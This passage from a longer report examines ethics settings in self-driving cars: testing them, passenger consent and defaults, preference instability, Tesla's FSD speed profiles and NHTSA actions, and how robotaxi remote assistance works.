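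A test should start with a prediction that could turn out to be false. For the knob, the prediction might be that, averaged over a defined set of scenes, raising *x* never increases the passenger's risk and never reduces anyone else's. Li and Okhrin's selfish mode would have failed the part about the passenger's risk at two of its three limits.

Engineers should then run every setting through the same scenes, changing nothing else. The scenes should include ordinary driving, near-crashes and some situations that are new to the software. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic car and three times with each of the other two, to cover different levels of uncertainty. They recorded the risks from every perspective, whichever risk the car was minimising, so they could see who faced more risk under each setting.

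The choice of measurements also matters, because distance alone would have made the altruistic setting look inconsiderate in the T-junction scenes. The altruistic car was on average closer to the nearest road user than the egoistic car was, at 3.6 to 4.0 m between centres compared with 4.1 m. It may have been closer because it waited while others drove past.

Engineers also need a check that doesn't rely on the planner's own risk estimates. If the planner underestimates how often cyclists wobble, its records will contain the same mistake. The simulator records everyone's true position, so engineers can use it to count collisions and near-misses and calculate impact speeds.

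Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Suppose the car hits someone in 1 percent of a set of difficult scenes, and a setting is meant to reduce that by 8 percent, to 0.92 percent. With separate random samples, engineers would need about 230,000 runs per setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they used identical scenes for both settings or measured near-misses, which are more common, but 75 scenes are far too few to confirm a small effect on collisions.

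Once a setting works under ideal conditions, engineers can add real road problems. They can hide pedestrians behind vans, mislabel cyclists, make the road wet and let other drivers react to the car. If two neighbouring positions become indistinguishable, the designer should merge them. If their order reverses, the setting isn't ready to offer. Engineers should also search separately for forbidden trades, such as accepting a certain death to avoid a small risk, because a good average can hide a few of them.

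The tests also have to cover the whole planner. Evans and colleagues warn in their 2023 chapter that adjusting other parameters, such as those for progress, can cancel out the intended ethical effect. They suggest fitting the ethical weights first, on selected dilemmas, and then tuning the rest of the planner alongside them. A later update that makes the car brake more gently could weaken a setting even if its weight stays the same, so engineers would need to repeat the tests after every change to how the car drives.

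## Obtaining a valid choice from the passenger

Even if a setting works as promised, the passenger has to understand what she is choosing. In medicine, a patient's signed consent is valid only if she is capable of deciding, knows the relevant facts, understands them and is free to refuse. A passenger's choice has to meet the same conditions, but she makes it on a screen, with no doctor there to notice if she is confused.

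One practical way to test whether a passenger understands her choice is to ask her what the car would do in a case she hasn't seen. She has made an informed choice if she can work out the answer. Otherwise, the manufacturer has a record that she tapped a button, but no informed choice from her.

Suppose a future car offers an adult travelling alone two positions on the knob that Contissa and colleagues proposed. At 0.5, her life counts as much as a stranger's, and at 0.2 it counts a quarter as much. Neither position favours her, because German and European rules forbid that in level 4 cars.

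### What to tell her

The passenger needs to know when the setting applies, whose risk it changes and by how much, and how reliable the car's estimates are. She should also know what the law already determines, who can see her choice, and whether it could affect her liability after a crash, but she doesn't need to know the formula behind the setting.

The size of the risk is especially important because people's answers depend on it. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, several about driving. In one 40-person experiment, participants became more willing to risk their own lives as their chance of survival rose, and the effect was already significant at a 25 percent chance. In another series of experiments, people who decided how a car should react weighed the driver's risk of injury against the pedestrians'. Asking a passenger whether she would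 die for a child therefore doesn't reveal whether she would accept a one-in-ten risk of dying to save one.

Participants in the last experiment in that series were also told what other drivers had chosen. They were more likely to put the driver at risk if they believed others had done so. A label such as "most popular" could sway a passenger in the same way, so designers should leave it off the screen.

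### When to ask

| Moment | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The buyer has days to think and can ask questions | She may not be the person who rides in the car |
| Account creation | Taxi customers see the question as well as owners | People hurry through sign-up screens |
| Start of a trip | The car can check who is on board | The passenger wants to leave, and daily questions would soon become routine |

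The passenger should probably make the choice in her account, but not during sign-up. The company could invite her to open the setting at home, let her come back to it later, and use the default until she decides. At the start of a trip, the car would only need to show the current setting and point out anything that changes it. For example, if a friend gets in, the car should tell her that it has returned to equal weight.

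A shared car needs a separate account for each adult. Otherwise, if the owner is willing to die to save a stranger, the car could apply that preference to someone who borrows it.

### Whose viewpoint the question should take

The Czech survey by Zackova and Romportl is relevant to how to phrase the question. Among the 363 people whose answers they compared, 73 percent of those who imagined sitting in the car chose to kill the pedestrian, as did 80 percent of those who voted on a rule for all cars. That difference was not statistically significant. Among those who imagined being in the car, 35 percent of women and 21 percent of men chose to sacrifice themselves, a difference just short of significance. Women and men voted similarly on the general rule. The answers of people who imagined being in the car also varied with personality.

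Zackova and Romportl regard this variation as bias, which is reasonable for a public consultation. But a personal setting should take into account the passenger's attitude to her own death, so the on-screen question has to be about her. The screen could also show her the same emergency from the pedestrian's position before she answers, since the pedestrian is also at risk.

### A sample screen

A designer might begin with this draft:

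> **Emergencies when you are travelling alone**
>
> Sometimes the car may have to put either you or someone outside at risk. How should it decide?
>
> ○ **Equal weight.** Your life counts the same as the other person's.
>
> ○ **More weight to others.** The car accepts up to four times as much risk to your life as it removes from one other person's. For example, it would accept a 30 percent risk to your life to spare someone a 10 percent risk to theirs.
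>
> ○ **I don't want to choose.** The car will use equal weight.
>
> You can change your answer before any trip.

Every sentence on the screen is accurate, but it could still mislead her in two ways.

The "More weight to others" option saves fewer lives than equal weight, though its name may lead passengers to think it saves more. In 100 emergencies like the example, swerving would kill about 30 passengers and going straight would kill about 10 pedestrians. With equal weight, the car would go straight. The screen should tell passengers to choose equal weight if they want as few people as possible to die.

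The percentages are also the car's estimates, though they look like facts. If the car underestimates the risk by a factor of two, a passenger who is shown a 30 percent chance of dying will face a 60 percent chance. The screen should show how large such errors can be, or the manufacturer should not offer the option.

After she chooses, the car can test her understanding with a new case. Suppose swerving would give her a 20 percent chance of dying, and going straight would give a pedestrian a 10 percent chance. She should predict that the car will go straight if she chose equal weight, and that it will swerve if she chose to give others more weight. If she gets it wrong, the car should explain why and give her another case, and it should keep using the default until she gets one right.

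### Defaults and mandated choice

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, measured the effect of defaults by asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 percent remained donors. With no default, 79 percent chose to donate.

Defaults also affect decisions about real money. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Under the new system, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of similar employees who had to sign up themselves.

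A manufacturer can't treat an unchanged setting as consent. The default needs a separate justification, such as a law that requires equal weight, and the manufacturer should record that the passenger made no choice. A default of 0.2 would be hard to defend because it would commit passengers to greater personal risk without their knowledge.

Mandated choice removes the default by requiring everyone to answer. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Gabriel Carroll and colleagues, 2009) describes a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Within three months, 69 percent had enrolled, compared with 41 percent when employees had to opt in but didn't have to answer.

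People who are forced to choose may not think carefully about the choice. In the 1990s, Texas required people applying for a driving licence to say yes or no to organ donation. About 80 percent said no, and the state later dropped the requirement. Some may have refused only because they didn't want to think about it at a licence office. A car that wouldn't move until its passenger decided whether it should sacrifice her to save a stranger would put similar pressure on her, and might strand someone who needed to get home.

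Mandated choice also assumes that everyone has a preference, but some respondents in the crash survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had none. The third option on the sample screen allows for this, but it brings back a default. That seems a fair compromise for a decision this serious, provided the company doesn't treat people who choose it as having consented to equal weight.

### Confirming the answer and asking again

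Software usually confirms an important choice with a pop-up, but this catches few unstable answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw some pairs of patients repeatedly. After every choice, a window showed participants which patient would get the kidney and let them go back.

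Participants went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Yet on controversial pairs, 12 to 14 percent of their answers differed from the choice they usually made, compared with 1 percent or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The pop-up might catch an accidental selection, but it can't show whether someone would give the same answer tomorrow.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analysed kidney choices from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer factors, while others varied without an obvious pattern.

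Asking the passenger on different days would therefore be a better way to confirm her choice. If each answer had an independent 14 percent chance of differing from her usual view, the majority of three answers would be wrong only about 5 percent of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice because people remember what they said, so their answers aren't fully independent. If her three answers disagree, the company could show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to keep the default.

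Once the passenger has a stable answer, the company should ask again only for a good reason. One such reason is a software update that changes what the setting does, because she agreed to the old behaviour. Her circumstances may also change, for example when she has a child, but the company should not monitor her life to find out. A yearly reminder would give her a chance to reconsider without adding many prompts.

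### What record to keep

The record should show which version of the screen the passenger saw, which options it offered, what she chose and when, how she answered the test question, and which software the car was running. After a crash, investigators could check whether the car had followed her instruction and whether she had received an accurate description of what she chose.

A record of a passenger's willingness to die is sensitive, and it could be used against her. A prosecutor or an insurer might want to know what she chose and how long she took to decide. The company should tell her this before she chooses, give her a copy of the record, and keep it out of its marketing data.

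### Whether a questionnaire can find a passenger's moral theory

A designer could try to identify the moral theory a passenger already holds instead of asking about one setting. Menus like the one Millan-Blanquel and colleagues proposed would need some way to do this, because few passengers know whether they are deontologists.

In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a University of Cape Town thesis, Seakgwa (2024) built and compared three prototypes. One used psychological questionnaires, another short scenarios about values such as fairness and loyalty. In the third, users chose which principle they would apply in a series of thought experiments. Each prototype assigned users to utilitarianism, deontology, egoism or divine command theory, which holds that God's commands determine what is right.

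Forty people started and 20 finished, most of them computer science students. They found all three prototypes acceptably easy to use, with average scores of 79.2, 71.4 and 73.1 on a standard usability scale where 68 is the threshold. The classifications were much less convincing. When users later rated plain descriptions of the four theories, only ten of the 20 gave their highest rating to the assigned theory alone. Five rated it equal to another theory, and five preferred a different one. The prototypes' scores also mostly had no statistical relationship to how people judged new dilemmas.

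The study had three to nine users per prototype, so it could detect only extremely strong relationships and can't show which method is best. Seakgwa suggests that the results may also be poor because most people don't have a single moral theory. That seems likely, and it favours asking passengers about particular settings. The usability scores are a concern for designers because a pleasant interface can give someone the wrong moral label without her noticing.

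### Text, virtual reality and real choices

A passenger who reads about an emergency might choose differently if she could see it. The studies that Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed show large differences in some cases. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can stop a trolley from killing five people only by pushing a large man into its path. In one experiment, 70 percent of those who faced the dilemma in virtual reality pushed him. Of those who read it, 20 percent called pushing acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. Each group had only 20 people, but a larger repeat of the experiment produced a similar gap.

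Choices in driving dilemmas seem less sensitive to how the dilemma is presented. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared text with realistic scenes, and virtual reality with an ordinary screen, in studies of 85 and 93 people. Participants chose which of two obstacles to spare. Their choices were largely the same across formats, except that they valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes of the second study. Only time limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds clearly changed the pattern of choices.

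This is reassuring for surveys about who a car should protect, but less so for the sample screen. The participants were mostly students, and they chose only between other people or animals, never their own lives. Studies of self-sacrifice disagree. In the experiment by Bergmann and colleagues, about 70 percent of the 189 participants were willing to sacrifice themselves for five to seven pedestrians. Another experiment, reviewed by Pucci and Gagliardi, had 15 participants and found no self-sacrifice. Virtual reality also poses no real danger, so it can't settle what passengers would do on a real road.

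An advance choice can be valid even if the person would act differently in the moment. People write advance directives partly because they want their considered view to prevail over what they might do in a panic. But the footbridge results suggest that a few lines of text can leave out something people care about, so a passenger could watch a short simulation of both options before choosing. The order matters, because in one trolley experiment people who started with virtual reality were more consistent across the two formats than people who started with text.

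### Learning preferences from driving

Software could also use a passenger's own driving to infer what she wants. This would spare her the questions, but people don't necessarily want a car to drive the way they do.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles, one of which was secretly their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, so a car that copied their driving would have been more aggressive than they wanted. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 percent misidentified their own style.

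Passengers may not notice such a mistake. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only 47 percent of participants clearly perceived differences between automated driving styles, and another 50 percent perceived them partially. A company therefore can't assume that a passenger who doesn't complain approves of what the software learned.

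Newer systems copy individual drivers more closely. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on questionnaires and simulator recordings from 30 people. The model combines a numerical profile of each person's habits with remarks such as "I'm in a rush". During training, a language model translated each remark into a minimum time to collision and weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. Experts reviewed the results.

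Under aggressive instructions, the simulated car kept an average of 26.4 m from the vehicle ahead and successfully completed 67.4 percent of its test routes, compared with 30.1 m and 71.6 percent under conservative instructions. A passenger who says she is late is asking for a quicker trip, but the system also reduces the safety margin. She may not know this, and the people around the car haven't agreed to it.

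*RESPOND* (2025) describes a more cautious design. When a user says the car should have accelerated, the system stores a rule such as "accelerate if the risk in front is below 0.6". It gives personal rules priority only when its overall risk score is below 0.75, so that a preference for sporty driving does not take priority in dangerous situations. Someone still has to choose the cut-off and check that the score is accurate.

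None of these systems could infer an answer to the sample screen. Ordinary driving records contain almost no examples of someone choosing between her own life and a stranger's, and a person who brakes late may still be willing to die for a child. Asking passengers about hypothetical cases and fitting a model to their answers would provide more relevant data. But *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that standard methods assume stable preferences, often expressed as a weighted sum. A weighted sum doesn't fit a passenger who would accept a 30 percent risk of death to save a child but would refuse certain death however many children it saved.

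### Why a vote is not personal consent

The largest source of hypothetical choices is the Moral Machine website. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2018) uses answers from 1.3 million of the site's visitors to build a system that could decide new cases.

The system learns a model of each person's preferences by estimating how much weight they give to features such as the number of victims. It then averages these models into one model of society's preferences. When a new dilemma arises, the system applies a voting rule to that model to pick an outcome. People's predicted preferences replace their actual votes on the case, an approach researchers call virtual democracy.

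Averaging people's settings can produce a rule that nobody chose. Suppose six of ten people set the knob to 0.45, slightly favouring pedestrians, and four set it to 0.8. The average is 0.59, which favours passengers, although most people wanted the opposite. A majority vote between the two settings would choose 0.45 and overrule the other four. Whoever picks the method of combining answers therefore affects the result.

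*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the averaging method for a population divided into a majority and a minority. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. If people exaggerate their answers to influence the average, and the process settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

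*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested voting rules designed to give groups a fairer share of decisions over time. It applied them to Moral Machine data, using a model of each country as one voter because earlier work had found that grouping people by country made predictions more accurate. Fairer rules could give a minority more influence, but having one voter per country leaves an individual passenger with even less say.

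Personal consent lets someone refuse for herself and change her mind later. A passenger who disagrees with the Moral Machine's average can do neither, even if she was one of its 1.3 million participants. A collective decision may still be the right way to choose a mandatory setting, since pedestrians have as much at stake as passengers. But its authority would have to come from a fair public process, not from a survey of website visitors.

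## Driving-style profiles as settings already in use

Some drivers already choose in advance how their cars drive themselves by selecting a driving-style profile, a mode that changes the car's speed, following distance or assertiveness. These profiles are the closest thing to an ethics setting in cars on the road today, because driving faster or following more closely puts other people at more risk.

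Tesla's profiles are the most relevant example. They are part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes on any type of road while a human watches. Despite its name, FSD is a level 2 system, so the person choosing the profile is a driver rather than a passenger. Tesla tells drivers in the owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model S at all times."

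### What the profiles change

The table combines the manual with Tesla's release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* reproduces.

| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Faster than Sloth | Slower lanes, few changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
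| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

The driver can switch profiles on the touchscreen or with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, even while the car is driving itself. The car keeps her choice for later trips. Speed limits, surrounding traffic and data from other Teslas also affect how fast it goes.

Tesla doesn't explain whether these profiles alter the following distance, but its first profiles did alter it. Cristovao's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'* lists those first profiles as Chill, Average and Assertive, and The Verge reported in January 2022 that Tesla's on-screen description of Assertive included a smaller following distance.

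Other makers offer following distance as a separate setting. Ford's manuals for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, have listed four distances, with the closest labelled "sport" and the farthest "comfort". Those labels describe how the ride feels to the driver, but the gap also affects the people in front. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second (28 m) apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car starts braking half a second later at 5 m/s². The rear car hits the front car at about 44 km/h, but would have stopped in time with a two-second gap.

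### Why speed is an ethical setting

A reviewer for the Tesla news site Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go at most about 10 mph above the speed limit. On a street with a 30 mph limit, that would mean 40 mph. The distances below assume a dry road and a half-second delay before full braking.

| | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking starts | 6.7 m | 8.9 m |
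| Braking distance | 11.2 m | 20.0 m |
| Total stopping distance | 17.9 m | 28.9 m |
| Risk of death for a pedestrian hit at this speed | About 19% | About 48% |

The risks of death are interpolated from Brian Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which estimated an average risk of 10 percent at 24.1 mph, 25 percent at 32.5 mph and 50 percent at 40.6 mph. Tefft used American crashes from the 1990s, so the figures for newer cars may differ. A 70-year-old pedestrian was about as likely to die as a 30-year-old hit by a car going almost 12 mph faster.

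If a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead, the slower car stops just in time. The faster car hits the pedestrian at about 30 mph, and the pedestrian has nearly a one-in-five chance of dying. The faster car saves its driver 30 seconds per mile. She also takes on some extra risk, but a seat belt and airbags protect her. A speed profile meets the definition of an ethics setting because it fixes in advance how much risk other people bear to save the driver time.

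### What drivers know about their choice

Someone who selects Sloth can predict fairly well what the car will do, because Tesla describes that profile in relation to the speed limit. But a passenger can't tell from descriptions like "faster" and "more quickly than Hurry" whether the car will drive at 35 or 45 mph on a 30 mph street.

According to a version of Tesla's manual from April 2025, drivers could set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. The October 2025 update replaced that control with the profiles. An owner soon complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, that the new limits were invisible to the driver and that every profile except Sloth could unexpectedly go 15 mph over (vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11695535*, 2025). In *NHTSA Complaint #11699081*, another owner reported that a car on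 Standard had accelerated to 76 mph in a 55 mph zone. NHTSA does not verify complaints before publishing them, so these are only two people's accounts, but they describe the problem one would expect when a named profile replaces a numerical setting.

Tesla's description of the profiles also leaves out their effect on other road users. The manual warns drivers to pay attention to pedestrians and cyclists while supervising the car, but that warning doesn't help them compare the danger of Hurry with that of Chill.

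The default may matter more than the descriptions. It changed from Standard in the April 2025 manual to Sloth by January 2026. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026), many first-time users become anxious when the car exceeds the speed limit, and a slower default lets them build confidence. Tesla North adds that it may also help with regulators. The studies of pension plans and organ donation found that people often keep defaults, but a driver with a queue of cars behind her has an immediate reason to change this one.

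Carmakers seem to have commercial reasons to offer both cautious and fast profiles. A cautious default attracts nervous newcomers, while a fast profile appeals to impatient drivers. Tesla promoted its Mad Max profile for people who are running late. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Tesla tested a mode with the same name in 2018 and withdrew it after a public outcry. Its return shows that the company expected some demand, but not how many drivers use it or whether it helps sell cars.

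### The rolling-stop recall

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of early users software that could roll through an all-way stop, a junction where drivers from every direction must stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), submitted to NHTSA, lists seven conditions for this behaviour. The driver had to enable it in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed good visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

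NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

Drivers had to switch on the recalled feature themselves, but their choice didn't make it acceptable for Tesla to supply software that broke a traffic rule. This supports Patrick Lin's argument that a manufacturer remains responsible for the options it sells.

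Regulators have been more tolerant of speeding than of rolling stops, which is harder to explain. At 5.6 mph, a car with a half-second delay before braking can stop in less than 2 m, whereas driving at 40 mph instead of 30 adds 11 m to the stopping distance. One possible reason for this tolerance is that a rolling stop breaks the rule every time, while speeding is so common among human drivers that a car keeping to the limit can seem out of place. Drivers have also long been able to set ordinary cruise control above the limit.

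NHTSA has objected to some speeding by FSD. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), NHTSA told Tesla in January 2023 that it was concerned about the software's behaviour in four road environments, and asked Tesla to file a recall. The summary in Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022* lists software that lets a car exceed speed limits among the things that increase crash risk. Tesla changed the software, but the April 2025 manual shows that drivers could still set the car to exceed the limit.

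### The "Mad Max" inquiry

NHTSA opened its formal investigation of FSD in October 2025, before it asked about Mad Max later that month, contrary to Jalopnik's headline. The investigation initially covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reported incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The main allegations were that cars had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes.

Later that month, drivers reported on social media that cars in Mad Max mode could exceed speed limits. NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025).

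NHTSA sent its detailed questions in December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The letter defines the alleged defect in terms of traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and gives red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings as examples. It does not mention speed profiles. For each incident, NHTSA requested many details, including the software version and the car's speed when it first alerted the driver, but not which profile was active. Investigators could still find the profile in the vehicle logs, if Tesla records it there. Without knowing the profile, they could not tell whether assertive profiles were involved in more violations than cautious ones.

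Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 19 January 2026. In March, the agency gave the company until 13 April for some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding about Mad Max itself. In August 2026, Tesla still listed the profile in its English-language manual for the Model 3 in Mexico. By then, Tesla had changed its description of Sloth from "under" the speed limit to "at or below" it.

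### Different menus and different regulators

Tesla does not offer the same profiles everywhere. When version 14 of FSD reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven reported that it included Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max. Whatever the reason, a manufacturer can offer different options in different countries, so a legally regulated range of settings would be technically feasible.

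European authorities disagree about how FSD handles speed. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system after running more than 1,000 tests, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also compared data from test cars using FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it. The Belgian region of Flanders then allowed the system on public roads. But newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden objected, arguing that it could not handle speed limits flawlessly and was unfit for icy roads. A separate newmobility.news article reports that Swedish investigators were surprised that it routinely exceeded posted limits.

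A Belgian road safety group later tested the system around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that the car broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. A test of one system in one area can't show how often such behaviour harms anyone, but it does show that an approved system can still break traffic rules.

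### Driverless cars

NHTSA's statement about the human behind the wheel cannot apply to a driverless taxi. In September 2026, someone petitioned the agency to investigate Tesla's Robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and linked to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles and no reported crashes. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition.

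If the allegation is true, the company alone is responsible for how fast those cars drive past schools. Letting riders choose a profile would do little to change that. A rider who selected Hurry would be like a customer asking a taxi driver to speed, and the driver would still get the ticket. An operator therefore has a stronger reason than the maker of a supervised system to keep every profile within the speed limit. A driverless service could still safely offer riders a slower or gentler trip.

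### Profiles as statements of values

Before Tesla introduced its current menu, Omoju Miller, then a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, proposed presenting such choices openly as moral ones, in a talk about "morality" settings at a conference in Aspen in July 2019. *Why Self-Driving Cars Need 'Morality' Settings* (Vanian, 2019) describes settings that would let owners decide whether their cars speed and pass others or keep to the limit. Owners who like to speed and cut people off could choose an aggressive mode, but they would be liable if the car then hit another vehicle.

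Tesla's profiles offer much the same choice without the moral label. Miller's label might make some people stop and think, and her liability rule would give them a financial reason to be careful. Insurance would weaken that incentive, though, and an owner's promise to pay compensation doesn't mean a pedestrian has consented to being hit by a speeding car. Miller's rule would also have to leave the manufacturer with some responsibility, as the rolling-stop recall did.

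Researchers at Arizona State University have tried to connect driving styles with values more systematically. In *CHARTOPOLIS*, Ulhas, Ravichander and colleagues (2022) describe a model city where people drive small robot cars by remote control, and a virtual copy for simulated driving. They observe that law-abiding drivers still differ in following distance and in how quickly they respond to traffic lights or a new speed limit. They argue that these differences reflect people's motives and moral priorities, and that drivers take ethical stances continually, not just in rare dilemmas.

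There is still little evidence linking driving style to values. Ulhas and colleagues mention unpublished data in which people who valued power more often reported an aggressive driving style, while benevolent people more often reported a considerate one. The aggressive drivers also had significantly more traffic violations. The researchers planned to give participants questionnaires about personality, values and driving style, then observe them in both versions of the city. They hoped eventually to build controllers that mimic at least these two kinds of driver.

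Even a strong link would not show what a user wants from a car on a particular day. A considerate person may select Hurry because she is late for a flight. Basu and colleagues also found that people don't always want a car to drive as they do. Copying an aggressive driver would reproduce the behaviour that endangers others, so a designer would need a reason beyond authenticity to do it.

### Why a speed profile is not a crash setting

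A speed profile affects how often dangerous situations arise and how severe they are, but it does not specify whom to protect once a crash is unavoidable. Someone who selects Mad Max accepts more risk for everyone around her, but she has not agreed that the car should kill a pedestrian to save her. Selecting Sloth likewise does not mean agreeing to die to save a pedestrian. Tesla's emergency braking is also separate from the profiles. When it activates, FSD disengages, so the profile no longer controls how the car drives.

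Sales of assertive profiles would therefore be weak evidence of how people would set the Ethical Knob. They would measure how much drivers value their time when the added danger is small and falls partly on strangers. NHTSA's tolerance of Mad Max so far is equally weak evidence that it would accept an egoistic setting, because the agency can hold a human driver responsible whenever a supervised car speeds.

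Drivers can also learn what a speed profile does by using it. If Hurry feels too fast, the driver can slow the car with the scroll wheel. She can't try out a self-sacrifice setting this way, and if she misunderstood it, she might not find out before a fatal crash.

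## Questions asked during the trip

Unlike a Tesla driver, a passenger in a driverless taxi can't adjust the speed or take over the driving herself. But some events during the trip give her, or somebody outside the car, tens of seconds or even minutes to answer a question.

### Who should answer

| Event | Who should answer | What the car does while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| A van blocks the lane, and the only way past crosses a solid line | Remote staff, though the passenger can choose another route | Stays far enough back to pull out or turn round |
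| A passenger seems ill | The passenger, then staff and the emergency services if she doesn't reply | Keeps going if it is near a hospital, otherwise heads for a place an ambulance can reach |
| A passenger wants a different destination | The passenger, or a parent if a child is travelling alone | Follows the old route until the new one is ready |
| The drop-off point looks unsafe | The passenger, from a list of stops the car considers safe | Drives on with the doors closed |

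Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a solid line to pass it. The line protects oncoming drivers, so the passenger can't give permission on their behalf. She also may not be able to see past the van from the back seat. But she can decide how long she is willing to wait. The car could tell her that another route adds four minutes and let her choose.

Illness is harder to handle because the car may not detect it. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo taxi on the way to a San Francisco hospital. According to CleanTechnica's *Now A Woman Has Given Birth In A Waymo* (2025), support staff noticed unusual activity in the car, called her and alerted 911. The car got to the hospital before emergency services could reach it, so stopping to wait for an ambulance would have delayed her care.

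Most unresponsive passengers are just asleep. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports 99 "sleeper" calls in Austin during Waymo's first nine months there. Staff first try to wake the passenger through the car's speakers and often call 911 if that fails, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*. Only about 3 percent of the calls end with a trip to hospital. A rider who plans to sleep could tell the car when she sets off, so that staff would try longer to wake her before calling 911.

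At a drop-off point, the passenger may know that she can't manage the steps or that someone she fears is waiting on the corner. The car is better able to check whether her door would open into a cyclist's path. She should therefore be able to reject any stop, but not to insist on a dangerous one.

### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, staff outside the car answer its questions or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, without steering it. Much of the public information about it comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the staff who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's letter gives the fullest account of how a request works:

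1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path. Questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get round an obstacle.
4. The car keeps driving and making its own decisions while it waits. It resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.
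5. If advice does arrive, the car checks it against what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

In one of Waymo's published examples, the car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars, and the company doesn't rely on them to prevent collisions. A separate American team handles crashes, the police and towing.

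Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl, then send a proposed plan for an agent to approve or replace. Zoox's staff monitor the whole fleet, but they give guidance only when a car requests it.

Tesla goes beyond remote assistance by letting its staff drive a stuck car remotely, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

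### Frequency, delay and staffing

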